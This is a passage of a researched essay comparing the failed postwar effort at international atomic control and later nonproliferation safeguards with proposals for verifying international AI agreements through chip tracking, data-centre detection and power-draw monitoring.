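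Other experts therefore could not point out what was wrong with it. The 97 per cent was a share of existing mines' output, and a government that badly wanted uranium could open new mines. The Soviet Union did so, and got much of its early supply from eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia. Barnard and colleagues had expected new deposits to be found, and Groves sat on the committee that endorsed their report.

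He also had a low opinion of Soviet industry, and in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1948 he compared it to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a rough calculation by Carl Shulman, who put Soviet output in 1946 at about fourteen times the total cost of the Manhattan Project. A programme of the same cost, spread over four years, would have taken less than 2 per cent of output a year. One historian estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one, but a dictator could have paid for it even at twice the price.

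### Who could see the evidence

In early 1946 Truman believed that the monopoly would last, a belief Zaidi and Dafoe trace directly to Groves. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard disagreed with Groves, but during the war the Manhattan Project's secrecy rules had kept them from arguing the point properly. Afterwards, Groves could answer critics by saying that they did not know what he knew. The public also gave his forecasts extra weight because they reasonably assumed that he had seen more secrets than anyone else. He had, but those secrets were mostly American, and the government had little information about the Soviet programme.

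Secrecy also hid the size of the American stockpile from people who needed to know it. A military plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force would need 98 bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities, with another 98 in reserve, but the country had fewer than ten. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few bombs there were. Officials who imagined a large arsenal would have overestimated both what the United States was giving up and how strong its bargaining position was.

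Ordinary Americans made the opposite mistake from Groves. In an October 1947 survey, about 60 per cent thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity. The Soviet government, meanwhile, knew how its own programme was going and learned about the American one from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

A more accurate forecast from Groves would probably have made some American officials more willing to compromise, but it could also have persuaded others to build bombs faster or attack sooner. Stalin's decision did not depend on what Groves told Truman, so the forecast explains why the American position was rigid better than it explains why the talks failed.

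### The spy scandal and the atomic energy law

On 16 February 1946 the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of a spy ring. Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. Groves told senators in a closed session that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Groves may also have been the newspapers' confidential source, though other historians suspect the FBI or the Justice Department.

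Congress was then deciding who should run atomic energy at home. The May–Johnson Bill of October 1945, which the army backed, would have let serving officers hold the top posts. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill of December proposed a full-time civilian commission and fairly open research. After the news of spying, conservatives toughened McMahon's bill. Its section on "Dissemination of Information" was renamed "Control of Information", and the bill now made all information about designing and making atomic weapons secret automatically, whoever discovered it.

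The Senate passed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 June 1946, two weeks before Baruch presented a plan that began with sharing knowledge. The Act stopped the sharing of atomic information even with Britain and Canada. It did not legally prevent international control, because a later treaty could override its rules. But any treaty would have needed approval from the Senate, which had just voted to tighten those rules.

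The domestic fight also hurt the supporters of international control. Republicans and conservatives, who sided with the military on the domestic law, tended to side with it on international control too. Bernstein found that American scientists spent far more energy in 1946 on getting civilian control at home than on analysing the plans for international control, and he thought they criticised the Acheson–Lilienthal Report less as a result. The scientists were also divided over the May–Johnson Bill, which Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported and most of their junior colleagues opposed.

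Historians disagree about how much Soviet espionage mattered. Craig and Radchenko argue that Truman was at first open to cooperation, but that cooperation became politically ruinous once the public knew about the spying. Herken doubts that the espionage did much to change American policy towards the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe see a major drop in support for international control among both officials and the public.

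The order of events partly supports both views of the Gouzenko scandal's effect. Byrnes published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report almost six weeks after the scandal broke, so the scandal had not put an end to the idea. But Truman chose Baruch during those weeks, largely to reassure Congress. The public had also been wary before the scandal. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.

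Calmer domestic politics might well have led the United States to make a more generous offer, but it is much less clear that the Soviet Union would have accepted it.

### A problem neither side could solve alone

Even if both governments had wanted a treaty and had faced no trouble at home, the Americans would still have needed inspection wide enough to rule out a hidden Soviet bomb, and the Soviet government would have feared what the inspectors might reveal. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

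The bomb was also tied to the balance of forces in Europe. As the United States sent its army home, many officials saw the bomb as a way to offset the Red Army. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the only choices were an enforceable agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies. Some policymakers also hoped that the monopoly would help in other negotiations. According to Atomic Archive, Soviet diplomats concluded that talks could not be fair while the Americans could use the bomb to force other countries to accept their plan.

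Bernstein similarly concluded that neither government was prepared to take the risks that the other required. If he was right, each side would have stopped making concessions when they became dangerous, and more skilful diplomats would have done no better. The dispute over stages and the limits on inspection in the Soviet plan of 1947 are consistent with this.

The trouble with saying that compromise was too dangerous is that a historian could say it of almost any failed negotiation. Governments also misjudge danger, as American officials did when they relied on a twenty-year monopoly. And neither government seriously tried a smaller deal, such as a halt to American bomb production in return for part of the uranium survey. Craig and Radchenko would answer that half-measures protected nobody against atomic weapons, so cooperation had to be total, and no two countries were less ready for that.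 This is persuasive about the last stages of disarmament, but a temporary halt in production would have exposed the Americans to much less risk.

### The calls for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to stop the Soviet programme by force. Zaidi and Dafoe list the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among them, and several writers argued for it in public. James Burnham, in *Struggle for the World* (1947), wanted to bring down the Soviet state by subversion, with air strikes if that failed. George Eliot's *If Russia Strikes* (1949) proposed an ultimatum to Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have the United States drop atomic bombs on its atomic plants.

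The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually associated with pacifism, also called for the United States to threaten war. One listener remembered him saying in a speech that America should attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. These are different proposals, since a country can threaten war in the hope of never fighting it. But a threat would have worked only if Stalin believed it, and the United States was in a poor position to carry one out.

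Even in 1948 the United States had only 50 bombs. It had trouble assembling and delivering them, and its planners struggled to select targets. The Red Army had shrunk from about 500 divisions to 175, but it could still have overrun much of Europe. The Western powers had roughly 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 men elsewhere on the continent. Zaidi and Dafoe expect that even limited strikes would have led to a general war, with millions of Soviet deaths and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies, though they say they have no clear source for these figures.

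Americans were also tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. Some officials thought an unprovoked attack was against American principles, and many believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union. Groves's forecast of a twenty-year monopoly probably also discouraged a preventive war, because a government that expected the monopoly to last that long had little reason to attack in the third year. Calls for preventive war became more common only after 1949.

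### What might have gone differently

The best argument for approaching Moscow before Hiroshima, as Bohr wanted, is that Roosevelt or Truman would have made the offer before Stalin launched his crash programme. Craig and Radchenko also think that Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. However, Stalin already knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies. Being told might have pleased him, but it would not have made the weapon less useful to him.

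Baruch could have offered milder terms in 1946 by dropping his demand on the veto and offering to stop making bombs while the survey went ahead. These changes would have met two Soviet complaints while weakening American security only modestly. Stalin would probably still have refused, because the plan would have kept the inspectors and the international managers, but the Americans would have learned more about what he was refusing.

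The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States". They would still have inherited a ruined country, a large army and a rival with atomic bombs. When Stalin did die, in 1953, his successors kept building bombs, but by then they had a working industry to protect.

What to expect from each change depends on which explanation is right:

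| If the main obstacle was ... | Approach before Hiroshima | Milder terms in 1946 | Stalin's death in 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin's wish for a bomb | Little effect | Little effect | Possible agreement |
| American unwillingness to take risks | Helpful only if Washington offered more | Possible agreement | Little effect |
| Domestic politics and secrecy | Helpful, because the public did not yet know of the bomb | Hard to get through Congress | Little effect |
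| The security problem | Somewhat less distrust | Smaller risks, but the same need for inspection | Somewhat less distrust |

Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required far larger changes than better policymaking in Washington. The possibilities they list include a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior place in the world, fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, equal strength in both atomic and conventional weapons, leaders who worried much more about an arms race, and a successful American attack.

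### One case and its lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, so removing one obstacle would probably not have saved the talks. In a hypothetical case where four independent obstacles each had a 50 per cent chance of preventing a treaty, the chance of getting past all of them would be about 6 per cent, and removing one would raise it only to 12.5 per cent. The real obstacles were not independent, since the American terms increased Soviet suspicion and the spy scandal hardened the American terms. Removing one might therefore have weakened the others, and small changes may have mattered more than the word "overdetermined" implies.

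This view is slightly at odds with Zaidi and Dafoe's caution about relying on a single case, because they think one large shock could have changed the outcome. Both can be right if the shock had to be as big as Stalin's death. They advise relying less on the outcome and more on how people formed beliefs and made decisions along the way.

One of their general lessons is that hard-headed officials can support a radical scheme, and that this support may be essential but disappears quickly when circumstances change. Truman and Baruch are their main examples. They also suggest looking for allies among officials about to retire, because Stimson made his boldest proposal when he had little left to lose. This advice seems doubtful, because Stimson left office on the day the cabinet discussed his plan and was not there to correct colleagues who thought he wanted to give away the bomb.

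The lesson about secrecy has better support. Groves's estimate was wrong by about sixteen years, but it went largely unchallenged inside the government because few people could examine the reasons for it. That would have been a serious failure of policymaking even if Stalin had been certain to refuse every offer.

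## What nuclear control became after 1949

After the General Assembly dissolved the Commission, governments brought back parts of the 1946 design one at a time, mostly in weaker forms, but none revived the Authority. The main body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and the main treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

| Part of the design | 1946 version | Later version |
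|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | States and firms own them |
| Uranium | The Authority controls it from the mine | Full accounting starts once it is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel |
| Inspection | International staff in every country | IAEA inspectors in countries without the bomb, while the superpowers check each other |
| Finding a violation | The Security Council, without the veto | The IAEA's board, by vote, without a veto |
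| Punishment | Penalties fixed in the treaty, without the veto | The Security Council, with the veto |
| Atomic weapons | Nobody keeps any | Five states keep them and promise to negotiate |
| Peaceful use | The Authority leases fuel and licenses reactors | Technical help, ordinary fuel sales and a small reserve |
| Order of steps | The United States disarms last | States without bombs renounce them at once, and the others have no deadline |

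### An agency that inspects but does not own

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear programmes give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international body, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, writes that this "Atoms for Peace" initiative aimed to create a supranational organisation that could possess nuclear material. The proposal included a small part of the consultants' idea, but Eisenhower did not ask any government to give up a plant or a bomb.

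The IAEA's statute allows it to hold nuclear material, but this role mostly disappeared because governments preferred to sell reactors and fuel to each other directly. The agency became an inspectorate and a source of technical help, and it can work in a country only under an agreement with that country's government.

Barnard and colleagues had warned in 1946 that a state could lawfully come close to a bomb under such a system. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Vermeer thinks Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of weapons, but he also quotes a judgement that it produced many of the most important parts of today's controls.

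### The bargain of 1968

In the early 1960s American leaders expected the bomb to spread quickly. President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have it by the 1970s. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight that might acquire it by 1973. The Soviet Union was worried too, and the two governments became tacit partners in trying to stop the spread. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

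The resulting treaty recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested bombs before 1967. Every other state that signed promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, these states kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

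This avoided the quarrels that had blocked the Baruch Plan. The superpowers did not have to admit an inspector, give up a plant or agree on who would disarm first, and the burden fell on countries that had no bombs.

The treaty was weak at first. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an extract from the same essay, compares it in its early years to a white picket fence and says it lacked effective verification. Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out, and the treaty was due to last only 25 years. France and China joined in 1992. According to Gaillot (2026), in *Is the NPT too big to fail?*, the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, then agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point plan in 2010.

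### Limits between the superpowers

The American and Soviet governments negotiated limits on their weapons directly with each other, without an international body. They checked these limits first by satellite and later with inspectors as well. Each side inspected the other, so neither had to trust a majority of other countries.

The last of these treaties was New START, which took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). The United States and Russia extended it for five years in 2021, but Russia suspended inspections after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

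New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, but President Donald Trump gave no formal reply. Trump wanted a better treaty that included China, which refused to negotiate because it had far fewer warheads. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold talks on keeping the limits.

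In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that nuclear risks should be reduced, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also repeated the statement from the 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev summit that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Their agreement is useful, but it does not limit any weapons or give anyone a way to count them.

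### What remained of shared ownership

International ownership survived best in Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The 1957 treaty that created Euratom made it the legal owner of fissile material in its member states. This is much weaker than what the consultants proposed, because the members keep the right to use the material, and they and their companies run the plants. France was also able to build bombs as a member, because the rule does not cover material for defence.

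The IAEA owns a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly one full load of fuel for a large power reactor. It finished stocking the reserve in 2019. A country can apply to buy this uranium if its normal supply fails for political reasons. The reserve is meant to assure governments of fuel so that they have less reason to build enrichment plants.

A fuel bank removes one legitimate reason for enriching uranium, but a government that wants the option of building a bomb can decline to use the bank and enrich its own. Under the 1946 design, that government would have had no right to build an enrichment plant.

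### How safeguards work, and what Iraq hid

In a country without nuclear weapons, the government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and gives it the design of each plant. The government then keeps accounts of the material and reports changes. Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with the material on site, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. If they find a discrepancy that the government cannot explain, the IAEA's board of 35 countries can find the state in breach and report it to the Security Council.

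Until the 1990s, inspectors spent nearly all their time at declared plants. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found nothing seriously wrong with the declared material. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings at the same site.

The Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq only after the country lost the Gulf War in early 1991. The inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear programme that used several methods, including the electromagnetic separation that the Americans used at Oak Ridge. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away.

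The IAEA already had the right to ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site but, as under the Soviet plan of June 1947, only if it had grounds for suspicion. In 1993 it had evidence and asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, was the main response to these failures. A government that accepts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building at a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for tiny particles of enriched uranium. The host may cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect commercial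 secrets, which eases the trade-off between transparency and security a little.

The Additional Protocol does not allow inspectors to search a whole country, and governments can refuse to sign it. By June 2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force, out of 191 with some kind of safeguards agreement.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 182 had agreements covering all their nuclear material, and 137 of the 182 also had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material, declared or undeclared, was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 182, about two in five. A European Union statement (EEAS, 2026) still gave the figure as 75, with the evaluation of another 63 states unfinished. Many of the remaining countries have hardly any nuclear material, so the proportion overstates the problem.

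### The record against the forecasts

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, fewer than the lowest of Kennedy's figures, 15. Nine have them now, because South Africa dismantled the six bombs it made.

The countries on McNamara's list were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Of these, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India and South Africa acquired it later, and the other four never did. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, also acquired it.

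It is harder to judge how much of this is due to the treaty. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. But West Germany and Japan also had American protection, the United States pressed several allies to stop pursuing the bomb, and bomb programmes were expensive. The treaty probably made it easier for governments to keep to a decision to renounce the bomb, since they could see inspectors checking that their neighbours had done the same.

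The failures are also fairly clear. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they did not break it. Iraq and Libya joined and ran secret programmes. North Korea left in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists staying ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's tasks.

The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 12,187 were left in January 2026, a fall of more than 80 per cent. Treaties explain only part of the fall, because they mostly limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads. Washington and Moscow scrapped thousands of other weapons voluntarily as the Cold War ended.

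The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for military use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745, and China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes these estimates, expects the total to start rising in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). Kristensen and Korda add that these figures are becoming harder to check, partly because Russia and the United States have stopped exchanging official data under New START.

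### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the hardest current test of safeguards. It is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and says it does not want a bomb. Before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, it had enriched 440.9 kilograms of uranium to 60 per cent.

By the formula used earlier for diluted uranium, enriching uranium from 60 to 90 per cent takes about 4 separative work units per kilogram of product, compared with 193 from natural uranium. A plant that would need a year to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium could do it in about eight days from this stock. About 42 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent contain the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. The whole stock would be enough for about ten, which agrees with the IAEA's estimate.

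The treaty sets no maximum level of enrichment. In 2015 Iran agreed to stay below 3.67 per cent in a separate deal with six other governments, but the United States left that deal in 2018. Iran thus came very close to bomb material in plants that inspectors were visiting, much as Barnard and colleagues had feared. The inspectors did at least find out about the stock and measure it.

In November 2026 the IAEA could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but none of the other sites. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that they were due to visit it the next day, when the attacks on Iran began. The article also rightly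 notes that an inability to check is not evidence of diversion.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a wider war. On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he also thought the request for access was probably meant to find out how well the American weapons had worked. Even if this was an excuse, an inspection report on a bombed tunnel would help anyone planning to bomb it again, so Iran faces the same trade-off that made inspection dangerous for the Soviet Union in 1946.

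The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that his staff had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025. Satellites can show whether buildings are being repaired, but they cannot find a few dozen containers of uranium.

The argument over the veto also came back with the 2015 Iran deal, which had a rule that Baruch might have liked. If one of the governments in the deal complained, UN sanctions on Iran would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. This supports Acheson's view that a voting rule cannot make a great power take part in a punishment.

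The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. Any permanent member of the Council could still veto new penalties.

### Whether mutual vulnerability made the difference

Boudreaux and colleagues offer an explanation for why these measures succeeded after the Baruch Plan had failed. In a 2025 RAND study, summarised in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. The two then had a common interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. When the Baruch Plan was proposed in 1946, only the United States had the bomb.

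By the mid-1960s, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could expect to win a nuclear war, and the main treaties followed within a few years. The IAEA fits this pattern less well, since its statute took effect in July 1957, a month before the first successful flight of a Soviet intercontinental missile.

The later measures also required much less than the Baruch Plan. Neither superpower had to open its territory to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by 1972 satellites had made the missile limits easier to check. Two states might have accepted such modest terms without being equally vulnerable. Vulnerability, better satellites and smaller demands all arrived in the same decade, so their effects are hard to separate.

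Mutual vulnerability may have been necessary for the superpowers' treaties, but it is clearly not enough to produce or preserve a treaty. Russia and the United States can still destroy each other, but they let New START lapse. India and Pakistan have both had the bomb since at least 1998 and have no treaty limiting their arsenals. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI findings reported in Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026), although both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

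### Near-misses and unequal rights

The later system left thousands of weapons in place, so its success depends partly on nobody using them, and that has been partly luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for that long. At 2 per cent a year the chance would be about 19 per cent, and at 5 per cent less than 2 per cent. The record makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it is consistent with a risk of 1 or 2 per cent a year, which few people would accept from a power station.

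Critics of the treaty's unequal rights complain that most countries have kept their side of the bargain while the five nuclear states have not given up their bombs. At the treaty's review conference in New York in spring 2026, one critic said it was "simply wrong" for nuclear states to expect restraint from others without disarming themselves (UN News, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*, 2026). InDepthNews (2026) reports that campaigners thought the conference's draft read as if the nuclear-armed states had written it.

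That conference ended on 22 May without agreement, the third in a row (AP, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). It worked by consensus, so in practice any of the 191 parties could block the result. The draft was only eight pages long (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Negotiators had already removed from it an expression of concern about North Korea's weapons and a direct call for talks on replacing New START (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).

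Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says the 11th NPT Review Conference failed mainly because governments could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's breaches of the treaty. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving future reviews. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue had also deadlocked the conferences of 2015 and 2022, and thinks such meetings should not focus on regional disputes.

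The Non-Proliferation Treaty stays in force, and inspectors keep their rights, even when a review conference ends without a joint statement. But governments without nuclear weapons can leave at three months' notice. Only North Korea has done so, but the treaty cannot stop others from leaving if they decide that the nuclear states will never disarm.

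## What could be measured and inspected in AI

Nuclear inspectors can weigh, seal and track uranium and plutonium from one plant to the next. In most proposals for inspecting AI, the nearest equivalent is compute, the processing power from specialised chips that is used to train and run AI systems.

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it on thousands of chips. Each pass slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The finished model is a file of weights. Running one copy to answer questions or do work, which developers call inference, takes far fewer chips than training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, argues for inspecting compute because leading models need so much of it and because machines are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

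### How AI compares with atomic energy

| Property | Atomic energy in the 1940s | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium, which every bomb needed | Advanced chips, which few firms make but many own |
| Visibility of plants | Enrichment plants and reactors were huge | Large data centres stand out, but small ones do not |
| Copying the finished product | Each bomb needed new fissile material | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
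| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | Unproven | Already large |
| Agreement about the danger | Hiroshima had shown it | Experts and governments disagree |
| Value of having more | Levels off once a state can surely retaliate | No obvious limit |

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe pointed out the last difference. The United States and the Soviet Union could tolerate small errors in counting each other's missiles, because a few extra would not have changed much. If a slightly better AI system gave its owner a real advantage, states would want much more accurate inspection.

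Zaidi and Dafoe think that AI has lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology, whereas Vermeer thinks the two are alike in requiring an extremely high level of technology and expertise. They may be describing different kinds of work. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but adapting a released model can take only a few.

They disagree more about how useful the comparison is. Vermeer thinks parts of nuclear control could suit AI if it threatens widespread harm, takes substantial resources to build and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. If developers could make dangerous models on ordinary computers, he would look instead to genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on limits among themselves in 1975. He also warns against repeating American export controls on encryption, which did not keep the software from people who badly wanted it.

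Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In response to critics who think the two technologies are too different, she argues that most of these works do not need a close similarity, because a failed plan can serve as a warning and a radical plan can widen the range of ideas people take seriously. She also considers it a useful lesson when a successful nuclear policy does not fit AI.

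Hatz convincingly defends history as a source of ideas and warnings. But inspectors need something to measure, so Vermeer's condition about physical assets must still hold. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's 2023 argument that inspecting AI might become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

### Counting chips at the factory

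Chips are easier to control at their source than uranium was. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain that depends on a few companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three other companies make the memory.

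Inspectors could record each chip's number at the factory and check that it arrived at a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production and seven include a registry of where chips are, but only three include inspections of the factories.

In principle, counting chips should be more accurate than accounting for plutonium, because a factory can number every chip, while some plutonium always stays in the pipes and tanks of a chemical plant. Errors in the chip count would come mainly from theft, false records and chips sold before the counting began. But chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at the factory gate could not be used to catch someone taking them out.

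The chips that companies already own are a bigger problem than new ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch AI's data, think much of the remainder is also traceable, which would leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. To rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, the records would have to account for all but 0.05 per cent.

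No treaty has yet created such a registry. The closest existing measures are the American export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that these controls do not themselves let officials check who uses a chip after its sale or detect its resale through a third country.

A government could try to avoid the count by building its own chip factory in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is currently infeasible for leading AI chips because the factories are too large and complex. But Ansari warns that chip-making is becoming less concentrated, so inspectors may not have this advantage for long.

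### Finding the data centres

A declared data centre is fairly easy to guard. Scher and Thiergart propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that inspectors install cameras to see whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips, and help watch the entrances used to move chips in and out. Scher and Thiergart think joint monitoring of the entrances could be ready in less than two years, and cite the rules of START, the 1991 missile treaty, as a precedent. Data centres already have fences and cameras, but their owners do not let rival governments use them.

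Hidden data centres are much harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how visible they are at different sizes, measured in H100s, a chip made by Nvidia:

| Number of H100s | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
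| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings |

The 10,000 chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where cooling towers look out of place, and the 100 chips would fit in a 12-metre container.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But even 10 megawatts is only a little over a third of the heat output of the small secret reactor described earlier, which would make enough plutonium for one bomb a year.

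Electricity records have a similar limit. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. A government could disguise one, for example by putting its chips beside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

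Inspectors could also rely on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A smaller data centre is harder to find from space, and it is also harder to find through people because it needs fewer staff.

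### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding a data centre proves much less than finding an unlicensed uranium mine would have under the 1946 plan, because companies lawfully use the same chips for chatbots, business software and scientific research. An AI inspector would also have to learn how the owner was using the chips.

Governments currently depend on what developers tell them. Ansari found that no independent technical check on training compute existed under the European Union's AI Act, the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) or Britain's voluntary system.

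Inspectors could measure the electric power that chips draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They took 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained models, ran them or did unrelated work. Their classifier told these three activities apart 97 per cent of the time, even for models absent from its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights, which causes a brief dip in power and does not happen when running a model.

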